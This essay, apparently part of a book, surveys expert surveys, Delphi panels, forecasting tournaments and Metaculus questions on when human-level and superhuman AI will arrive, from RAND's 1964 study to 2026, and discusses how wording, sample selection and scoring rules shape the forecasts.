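RAND's Delphi technique dates from the late 1940s, and its best-known early use in long-range forecasting began in 1963. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants.

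Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first round, the science panel listed 49 inventions that its members thought were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. In the second, members divided the probability of each invention among several time periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member gave it a 50% chance. Members could reconsider their answers in the last two rounds.

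Two items in the final results concern machine intelligence. The first is the "availability of a machine which comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". Comprehending a test meant only being able to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The second is "man-machine symbiosis, enabling man to extend his intelligence by direct electromechanical interaction" between his brain and a computer.

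| Item | Panel | Median year | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ score above 150 | Automation | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 |
| Brain joined to computer | Automation | 2010 | 1985 to 2600 |
| Brain joined to computer | Science | 2020 | 1990 to never |

In the second round, the automation panel considered when computing machines would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of its members thought this would never become likely. Gordon and Helmer then replaced this question with the one about IQ tests. The median answer in the third round was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Before the last round, the panel read a minority's argument that problems such as general pattern recognition would be solved within 20 years. In that round, the median moved to 1990 and the range of the middle half shrank from 40 years to 16.

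Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how clearer wording helps a panel to agree. But the new question described something much easier to achieve, since a machine could score very well on a printed test and still be unable to run a shop. The science panel had considered an item almost identical to the original, and its consensus was that machines would not become the leading intelligence for decades, if ever. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 2000 nonetheless includes "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" and omits the doubts about the broader claim.

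The organisers therefore came closest to asking about superhuman intelligence in a question that they dropped halfway through the study. They also did not ask whether machines would design better machines, the idea that Good published a year later.

Repeated rounds can make a panel agree without making it more accurate. The automation panel was unusually confident about the IQ date. Across the study, the middle half of the answers typically covered about as many years as lay between the survey and the median date. The median date for the IQ item was 26 years away, but the final range was only 16 years, and no machine had achieved such a score even by 2000.

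Gordon and Helmer acknowledged weaknesses in the study. Members joined and left between rounds, many questions were ambiguous, and few people could have been expert in everything their panel covered. They also accepted that they had not pressed dissenters hard enough for reasons, so the group might have dismissed an unusual view that was correct. The panels could not be expected to foresee breakthroughs that nobody had imagined. Herman Kahn, formerly of RAND, explored the same decades through scenarios instead.

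A decade later RAND published a critical analysis of Delphi by one of its own researchers, Harold Sackman. He argued that people may move towards the median under pressure to conform, even when they answer anonymously. Polling people only once, as most later surveys of AI researchers did, avoids some of this pressure, but then respondents don't have to answer each other's objections.

### Two studies from 1973

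Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had worked with Good and Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it. He asked them how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human, and reported the results in *Nature* in 1973. Very few expected one within ten years, and most chose 20 years, 50 years or more than 50.

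Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of the respondents considered it negligible, most of the rest substantial, and a few overwhelming. So concern about a takeover was already common among AI researchers in the early 1970s, including people who did not expect human-level machines for decades.

The other study, *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), used the Delphi method to consider plausible applications of AI and how each might affect society. Firschein and colleagues worked at the Lockheed Research Laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute, where the uses of AI were a practical matter. Applications make better survey questions than general intelligence in one respect, because people can more easily agree on whether a product exists.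 But a list of products cannot show when machines will surpass people in general, for the same reason that the IQ item could not.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Two were attendees of conferences on the theory of AI or on artificial general intelligence. The third was members of the Greek association for AI, and the fourth was the 100 most cited authors in the field. They invited 549 people, of whom 170 (31 per cent) replied.

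Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Assuming that science would continue without serious disruption, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of existing by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

They then asked about the step from human-level to superhuman machines, which bears directly on Good's argument. Respondents estimated how likely it was that, once HLMI existed, machines would soon greatly surpass every human at most professions. The median answer was 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within thirty. Most respondents therefore expected superintelligence to follow, but few expected the rapid jump that Vinge had described.

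The composition of the sample affected these results. About 68 per cent of the replies came from people who had attended the two sets of conferences, which the people running the survey had helped to organise. People who travel to a conference on general intelligence probably find the idea more plausible than most AI researchers do. The 29 of the 100 most cited authors who replied gave 2050 as their median date for HLMI, ten years later than the whole sample. They put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI at 50 per cent, compared with 75 per cent among all respondents. Their answers may also be unrepresentative, since the other 71 did not reply.

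### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, avoided the problem of conference audiences by inviting everyone who had recently published at leading AI venues. Its first survey, in 2016, went to authors at two machine-learning conferences, and by 2023 it was inviting authors from six venues. The group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that almost all the questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022, which makes the answers easier to compare. The group ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

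AI Impacts defines HLMI much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom do, requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents judge whether such machines are feasible, not whether they have been adopted. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, which is the second method described above.

| Survey | Replies | What HLMI must do | Year with a 50 per cent chance |
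|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | Same as 2016 | 2042 |

Both the definition and the people surveyed changed between the first two rows, so the 21-year gap does not show that experts became more pessimistic. The later rows are more comparable. The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and many researchers had probably expected such a system to take longer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also reports that the 2023 respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI by 2027.

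Part of the change could come from different respondents, because AI Impacts added four venues in 2023. A repeated panel, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is a better way to track changes of mind if the same people keep taking part.

### Tasks and occupations

A change in wording can move the forecast date much further than ChatGPT did. AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour, which becomes possible when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Because occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should become possible no later than HLMI, when machines can do every task.

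Respondents in 2023 put it much later:

| Milestone | 10 per cent chance | 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 |

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap between the 50 per cent dates comes from the questions, not from differences between the researchers who answered them. There was also a gap in 2016, when respondents asked for the year with a 50 per cent chance typically chose one 40 years away for HLMI and 90 years away for full automation. The gap was even wider among respondents who gave a probability for a fixed date. They typically put the chance within 20 years at 10 per cent for HLMI and 0.01 per cent for full automation.

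The order of the questions may explain some of this. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. After picturing such a job, they would easily think of obstacles. "Every task" is more abstract, and a respondent may imagine a long list of computer tasks without picturing a surgeon. People may also think an occupation involves something beyond its tasks, such as responsibility for the result.

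The form of the answer also affects forecasts, though less. People tend to give later forecasts when asked how likely an event is by a fixed year than when asked by what year it will have a fixed probability of happening. AI Impacts asks half the respondents each way and combines the results. The fixed years are at most 50 years ahead, so for respondents who are given them, a date like 2116 depends heavily on the curve AI Impacts fits to their answers.

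Nobody has shown that one wording reveals what researchers really think. Some may have no settled view until asked, and the question then helps to form it. Quoting 2047 without 2116 therefore makes expert opinion look much more definite than it is. The 50 per cent date for full automation also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116, so the direction of change is more reliable than either date.

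### Opinions on an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts also presented respondents with a version of Good's argument, in which AI systems that do nearly all research and development speed up technological progress more than tenfold in less than five years. In 2016, 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent gave it about an even chance, and half thought it unlikely. In 2022, 54 per cent gave it at least an even chance, and the answers in 2023 were similar.

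These answers changed much less than the dates. Many researchers evidently came to expect HLMI sooner without becoming more convinced that an intelligence explosion would follow. This makes sense, since impressive new models are evidence about how soon machines will match people but provide little evidence about the returns to research after that.

Other questions in the 2022 survey produced less dramatic forecasts. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. The two-year figure matches Müller and Bostrom's, although the samples and definitions differ. Someone can consistently accept the explosion argument and still give a low figure for two years. The argument allows up to five years, and it concerns the pace of technology, which could rise tenfold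 before machines became vastly better at every job.

The question also combines several claims. A respondent might reject it because of diminishing returns, slow experiments or tasks that are hard to automate, and a single answer does not show which. Field later interviewed far fewer people but could ask them to explain their reasons.

### Who replies

A large sample reduces random error but does not correct for bias from people not answering. The response rate for AI Impacts' surveys was 21 per cent in 2016, 17 per cent in 2022 and about 15 per cent in 2023. If 15 of every 100 people reply and half of them expect HLMI before 2047, the true share could be anywhere from 7.5 per cent, if nobody else expects it by then, to 92.5 per cent, if everybody else does, although neither extreme is plausible.

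AI Impacts looked for signs of bias, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that, for example, one kind of researcher dominated the results. But within each group, the researchers who responded may still hold different opinions from those who didn't. Some may ignore the invitation because they think predictions about superhuman machines are silly, and others because they think the machines are coming so soon that a survey is a waste of time. Comparing the known characteristics of the two groups would not reveal either reason.

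It also matters who is surveyed. Authors at AI conferences know how current systems work, but to answer the HLMI question they must also judge what machines will cost compared with human workers in every occupation. Economists, engineers and people who do those jobs may know more about that. Gordon and Helmer faced the same difficulty in 1964 and suggested that respondents rate their own competence on each question. These ratings would help separate informed answers from guesses, though people misjudge their own competence.

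### Knowing AI and predicting it

Researchers with similar technical knowledge have given very different dates. In a 2016 survey, respondents from Asia gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 30 years, while respondents from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. All of them had published at the same two conferences and could read the same papers, so differences in how well they understood the algorithms probably don't explain the gap.

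Fisher and Severini suggest that even a detailed understanding of today's systems leaves the character of AGI uncertain, because AGI does not exist yet. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's view that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament. Hinton attributed his own fear of catastrophe partly to being "mildly depressed". He was talking about whether AI will turn out well, but temperament could also influence guesses about when AGI will arrive.

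Technical knowledge should help more with the near future, because the next system is likely to resemble the last. The AI Impacts surveys include dozens of narrower milestones, and in 2023 the respondents gave several of them at least a 50 per cent chance of being feasible by 2028. These included AI building a payment-processing website from scratch and writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician. Unlike the question about HLMI, such questions give researchers a chance to learn from their mistakes.

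Experts can be very wrong even about specific milestones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but OpenAI claimed such a result in September 2026, though mathematicians have not finished checking it. The 1964 automation panel made the opposite mistake and expected its IQ machine too early. Experts' weak record is therefore a reason to widen the range around a survey's median, but it does not show whether the median is too early or too late.

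## Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms

Researchers who answer a survey lose nothing if the dates they predict turn out to be wrong. Tournament organisers try to change this by scoring forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a party a 70 per cent chance of winning an election scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it wins and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it loses. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

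Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by stating the probability they believe. If this forecaster believes the probability is 70 per cent and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she said 90 per cent to sound confident, it would be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for someone who always says 50 per cent.

Average scores depend on how hard the questions were, so they can only rank people who answered the same ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting sunrise would not be impressive. A score on a single question also depends heavily on luck, so it takes many questions to measure skill, and organisers can collect enough results only if most questions resolve within months or a few years. Superforecasters earned their reputation on such short-term questions. According to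 *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they stayed accurate over several years, but the questions were about geopolitics.

### Why superhuman AI is hard to score

Superhuman AI can arrive only once, so forecasters would get a single score for it. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 6 per cent. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0036, a trivial difference in favour of the first. If the right probability was 6 per cent, the scores had a 94 per cent chance of favouring the worse forecaster. The better forecaster would eventually come out ahead over hundreds of similar events, but no such events exist.

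Scores and prizes also fail to encourage accurate forecasts of events that would end ordinary life. If a forecaster gives human extinction no chance and is wrong, nobody will be left to collect the winnings. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, 168 people put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1 per cent. They may sincerely believe this, but points give them no reason to choose a higher number. Prediction markets have a milder version of the problem, since money may be worth little to the winner in a world of enormous abundance or one without property rights.

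Vinge's singularity is even harder to turn into a forecasting question than superhuman AI. A competitor in the 2026 Metaculus Summer Cup wrote in the newsletter Telling the Future that they expected people to soon stop being the most capable actors, but did not know whether a singularity was approaching.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that the best AI systems equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. However, AI forecasters did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Many questions about superhuman AI are conditional, because people want to know what will happen if it arrives. AI forecasters also have no more of a track record than people do on questions that resolve decades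 from now.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to overcome some of these difficulties in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Last, they read another team's arguments before making their final forecasts.

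The Forecasting Research Institute could not pay people for being right about 2100, so on long-range questions it rewarded those who best predicted other participants' forecasts and gave prizes for persuasive explanations. The first reward is based on the assumption that someone who understands a subject well will also know what other informed people forecast. Its drawback is that a person with a correct but unusual view gains by predicting the usual one. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgement, or people with ordinary views may find it easier to guess what others think.

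The table gives median probabilities for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. In the two AI rows, "experts" refers to the AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

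The groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months of debate.

There was less debate than the tournament's design suggests. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. Participants who later commented on the institute's announcement described long threads of written comments between mostly anonymous people. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details of his own forecast. Better discussion might still not have settled the disagreement, because the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators and so could expect little evidence in the next few years about which group was right. The two groups were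 also about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Some of the gap may come from who took part. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The answer format may also matter. When the institute asked the public about extinction, the median estimate was 5 per cent for answers given in percentages and 1 in 15 million for answers given in odds. An institute employee expected the format to affect the tournament's participants less, which is plausible, but the tournament did not test this.

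In a follow-up in spring 2023, the institute asked people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it how likely AI was to do humanity severe harm within a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore seems to concern how soon very powerful AI will arrive and how quickly people can adapt to it.

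### Deciding whether AGI has arrived

The 2022 tournament and a survey that followed it used several resolution criteria for very advanced AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives these medians:

| What has to happen | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes four tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050 | 45.5% by 2050 |
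| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

The four tests were a two-hour Turing test in which judges tried to identify the machine, questions from many academic fields, programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the system had to learn within 100 hours of play.

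Superforecasters thought a machine would probably pass these tests by 2060, but they gave only a 13 per cent chance that AI would be able to replace human labour by 2070. The comparison is inexact because only about 30 superforecasters answered the first two questions, while 78 answered the last two in the later survey, which offered no reward for accuracy. Still, such a wide gap suggests that many of them did not expect a machine that passed the tests to be able to do people's jobs.

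Each rule has a weakness. Specific tests are easy to score, but companies may build systems that pass them and can do little else, or very capable systems that nobody tests. A human judge can use common sense, but forecasters must then predict the judge's opinions as well as the technology. Data on economic growth are public and hard to fake, but growth might not rise until years after AGI arrives if regulation or an energy shortage slowed adoption.

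### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a three-year series of monthly surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Members of the public also answer the surveys. More than half of the 76 computer scientists are professors. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and explained their answers in writing.

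LEAP used a demanding definition of AGI in its April and May 2026 wave. The system must be on sale, and in every mainly non-physical occupation it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. More than half of LEAP's panelists must also agree that such a system exists.

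The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. When the condition is included, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 per cent only around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people.

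The superforecasters' date was slightly earlier than the experts', whereas in 2022 it had been 14 years later than the experts'. The questions and the experts were different, so this doesn't show how much anyone changed their forecast. LEAP provides better evidence of that because the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026. They used a scale of technological importance on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2026 the experts put the chance of a 10, the rating closest to a singularity, at 11 per cent.

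Letting a panel's opinion decide the answer caused problems with an earlier LEAP question. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and predicted what percentage of panelists would later choose each one. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as probabilities. But a forecaster who expects 30 per cent of panelists to choose "rapid" may be certain that rapid progress will not happen and expect some colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected its report after readers complained, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected that even the "slow" description was close to AGI, which left people who expected less with no suitable answer. The later AGI question avoids confusing vote shares with probabilities by asking for the probability of a majority, but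 panelists still have to predict a vote.

LEAP's next wave, in May and June 2026, covered harms from AI rather than dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050.

### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which combines the answers into a community prediction and gives more weight in its rankings to accurate forecasters. Its two best-known AI questions both opened in 2020. The first, which now concerns "weakly general AI", was originally Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system had to:

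- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition;
- score at least 90 per cent on sentences that require common sense to interpret;
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training;
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

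If people disagreed about whether a system qualified, the question's author and two AI experts would vote.

The "first general AI system" must meet harder criteria, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces. It must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, answer at least 90 per cent of questions correctly across many academic subjects, solve programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car.

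The table shows how the medians changed. The early medians come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the 2025 medians come from stored copies of the two question pages, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020).

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Source |
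|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
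| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Most of the early drop happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Metaculus forecasters therefore reacted sooner than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, whose median forecast hardly changed until 2023. But from 2023 to mid-2026, both dates moved later even though AI systems were improving quickly.

The wording may explain some of this. By 2026 AI systems were producing research mathematics, so the SAT was no longer hard for them. But a company that trains its models on much of the internet would struggle to show that they had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. A judge can also identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer forbids, and developers have little reason to build one that hides that it is an AI. Forecasters who learned this could reasonably have moved their dates later without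 lowering their opinion of AI's abilities.

In October 2026 forecasters gave roughly a 25 per cent chance that the question on weakly general AI would resolve to 23 September 2026 or earlier. A past date is possible because, under the original rules, the question resolves to the day when developers first publicly described a system that later qualifies. Some of the remaining uncertainty is therefore about how judges will rule on existing systems.

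Metaculus also has a question about the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, which is close to Good's argument. Adding the October median of 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered this one, compared with about 1,800 for the first. Even so, it is hard to see how superintelligence could arrive before a general system, unless forecasters expect the model car requirement to delay the latter. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* thought the requirements were probably too easy instead. They gave a 76 per cent chance that the system that settles the question would not deserve to be called AGI, though the market had very little play money at stake.

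### How much definitions explain

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tried to compare specialists' dates by applying one definition to all of them: AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It admitted that this definition fit some of the forecasts only loosely. The table uses each forecast's own terms instead.

| Forecast | What must exist | Condition | Median |
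|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | A system that passes four fairly easy tests | None | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher | No deliberate, substantial slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | A system that passes harder tests, including robotics | None | 2030 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
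| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals in all non-physical work | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Same as above | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |

The AI Futures date depends heavily on the condition that development proceeds at full speed. Someone who gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2027 under that condition, but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, should give an overall chance of 42 per cent. Because this is below 50 per cent, their median would fall after 2027.

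Definitions also explain much of the gap between the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts. Metaculus requires only one good demonstration with a model car, whereas LEAP requires a system that outperforms professionals in every office job. The survey dates matter too. The Metaculus median for general AI moved earlier by more than two years between June and October 2026, and LEAP's panelists might also have moved their forecasts if the institute had asked them again.

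Forecasts still differ widely when their definitions are similar. The AI Futures forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. LEAP defines AGI similarly, but its experts' answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039. Differences in wording and six months of news cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide.

Forecasters with good records disagree in the same way. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful tournament forecasters, gave AGI a 31 per cent chance by 2030. Their criterion was a Turing test in which the machine competes against an exceptionally able person who can consult experts. A few months earlier, the superforecasters in the institute's tournament had given a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030.

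The written arguments from that tournament suggest a likely reason. Hadshar quotes a team whose members split over whether to extrapolate from the impressive models of the previous year or two, or to take the long view that people had made over-optimistic predictions about AI for 75 years. A forecaster's record on elections and wars doesn't show which approach is better for AI. The white-collar forecast will at least resolve soon, if people can agree on whether such a system exists. If no such system exists by the start of 2028, a forecaster who said 50 per cent will score 0.25 and one who said 5 per cent will score 0.0025. If one does exist, the second forecaster will score 0.90.

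## How professional futurists treated the singularity

Unlike tournament forecasters, professional futurists seldom give scorable dates for the arrival of superhuman machines. Readers have to infer what they thought of the idea from the futures they described and what machines could do in them.

### Kahn and Wiener's surprise-free world

In the mid-1960s the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up a Commission on the Year 2000, chaired by the sociologist Daniel Bell. Herman Kahn, who had left RAND to help found the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener wrote a framework for the Commission. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, calls their 1967 book one of the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. A shorter version appeared in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the Commission's first publication.

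Kahn and Wiener began with 13 long-term trends in Western society, including rising wealth, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and an "increasing tempo of change". They grouped the events of the century into 33-year periods to see how the trends had combined, then projected population, output and similar quantities to 2000. They called the result a "surprise-free" projection, meaning one that seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility. This took more judgement than simple extrapolation. Extending then-current growth gave a world population of about 7.2 billion in 2000, but they expected growth to slow and used 6.4 billion.

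The projection leaves out ten groups of possible surprises, including war, revolution, economic depression, cheap doomsday weapons, new mass movements and the "psychologically upsetting impact" of new techniques and ideas. Even the least surprising future can be unlikely. If ten independent surprises each had a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 35 per cent. Kahn and Wiener accepted that a third of a century without many political and technological surprises would be very surprising. They thought that hardly anyone in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of the major events of the following 33 years.

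To allow for other outcomes, they added eight "canonical variations" on their standard world. Two are more integrated, three more inward-looking and three more disorderly. Variations within each group depend on such things as the strength of communism, the morale of the democracies and the dynamism of Europe or Japan. Machines have the same abilities in all eight.

The Daedalus article lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought almost certain by 2000. Number 76 is the use of computers for translation, medical diagnosis, design and other professional work and, "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". They included the last 50 items partly to show how easily they could fill such a list. The computer applications they marked as controversial were automated management, central stores of personal information and the surveillance of individuals.

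They went further in the book. Computer performance had been rising about tenfold every two or three years, and they thought computers would probably match or surpass some of the most distinctively human intellectual abilities by 2000, perhaps including creative ones. They added that if computers turned out to be unable to do this, it would be one of the century's most important discoveries. But they put "true" artificial intelligence on a separate list of less likely possibilities. *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review of the book, mentions other developments they considered less likely, such as robot athletes at the Olympic Games and fetuses made in a laboratory.

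Kahn and Wiener expected machines to surpass people at some kinds of thinking, but they did not build a scenario around that expectation. Their standard world has accelerating change but no machines that design better machines, although Good had published his argument about an intelligence explosion two years earlier.

Professional futurists did not generally underestimate computers. Albright (2002) found that about 80 per cent of the computer and communication forecasts on one list of 100 were good and timely, compared with less than half in every other field. Predicting that a technology will improve is evidently easier than working out how a large enough improvement would change everything else.

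Kahn expected wealth to cause a break in history. In *The Year 2000*, a lecture at Tufts University, he said that the only interesting events of the past million or two years were the beginning of farming and the industrial revolution. He expected a third change at least as large. He gave rough figures for yearly income per head of $50 to $200 before industry, $500 to $2,000 in industrial societies, and $5,000 to $20,000 in "post-industrial" ones, where he expected about a fifth of the world's people to live by 2000. He thought people would then work less and worry more about the meaning of their lives. Hanson later used the same two revolutions to suggest that a third might come from machine intelligence.

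This was a common view of automation at the time. Time's *The Futurists* reported a forecast that by 2000 machines would produce so much that every American would in effect be independently wealthy, and the major problem would be how to use their leisure time.

### The Commission's view of computers

Bell distrusted this kind of excitement. In Daedalus he wrote that the gadgets of the United States in 2000 would be more like those of 1967 than different. But he thought the computer's impact would be "vast", and imagined a national system with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices that would provide library services and take retail orders. He expected it to change intellectual life and organisations more than daily life. He thought people would use computers, along with simulation and mathematical modelling, as tools for making decisions.

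The Commission's members had also recently seen people exaggerate what machines would do. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a social scientist who had served in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, recalled that high unemployment in 1961 had led to widespread alarm about automation. Government statisticians saw no sign in their productivity figures that automation would eliminate jobs on a large scale, and Moynihan thought they had turned out to know more than the alarmists.

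Another contributor, the political scientist Fred Iklé, used the term "guiding prediction" for one that helps people choose between courses of action. Other predictions entertain people or satisfy their wish to know how the future turns out, and Iklé put nearly all social predictions beyond 2000 in the same category as futuristic novels. By this standard, a forecast that superhuman machines will arrive and make everything afterwards unknowable is of little use, because it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

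Iklé allowed that a novel could sometimes provide guidance. In 1914 H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" after reading a popular book on radium. Scientists had written that people would one day release the energy in uranium, and Wells worked out what this would mean in a world that still fought wars. Kahn and Wiener had a technical forecast for computers, but neither they nor their fellow forecasters took the similar step of asking what institutions would do with machines that could outthink them.

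### Wild cards

Kahn and Wiener listed surprises in order to set them aside. Later futurists called such low-probability, high-impact events "wild cards". Three research institutes, in Copenhagen, Paris and California, published a collection of wild cards for business planners in 1992. The American futurist John Petersen popularised the idea in his 1997 book *Out of the Blue*.

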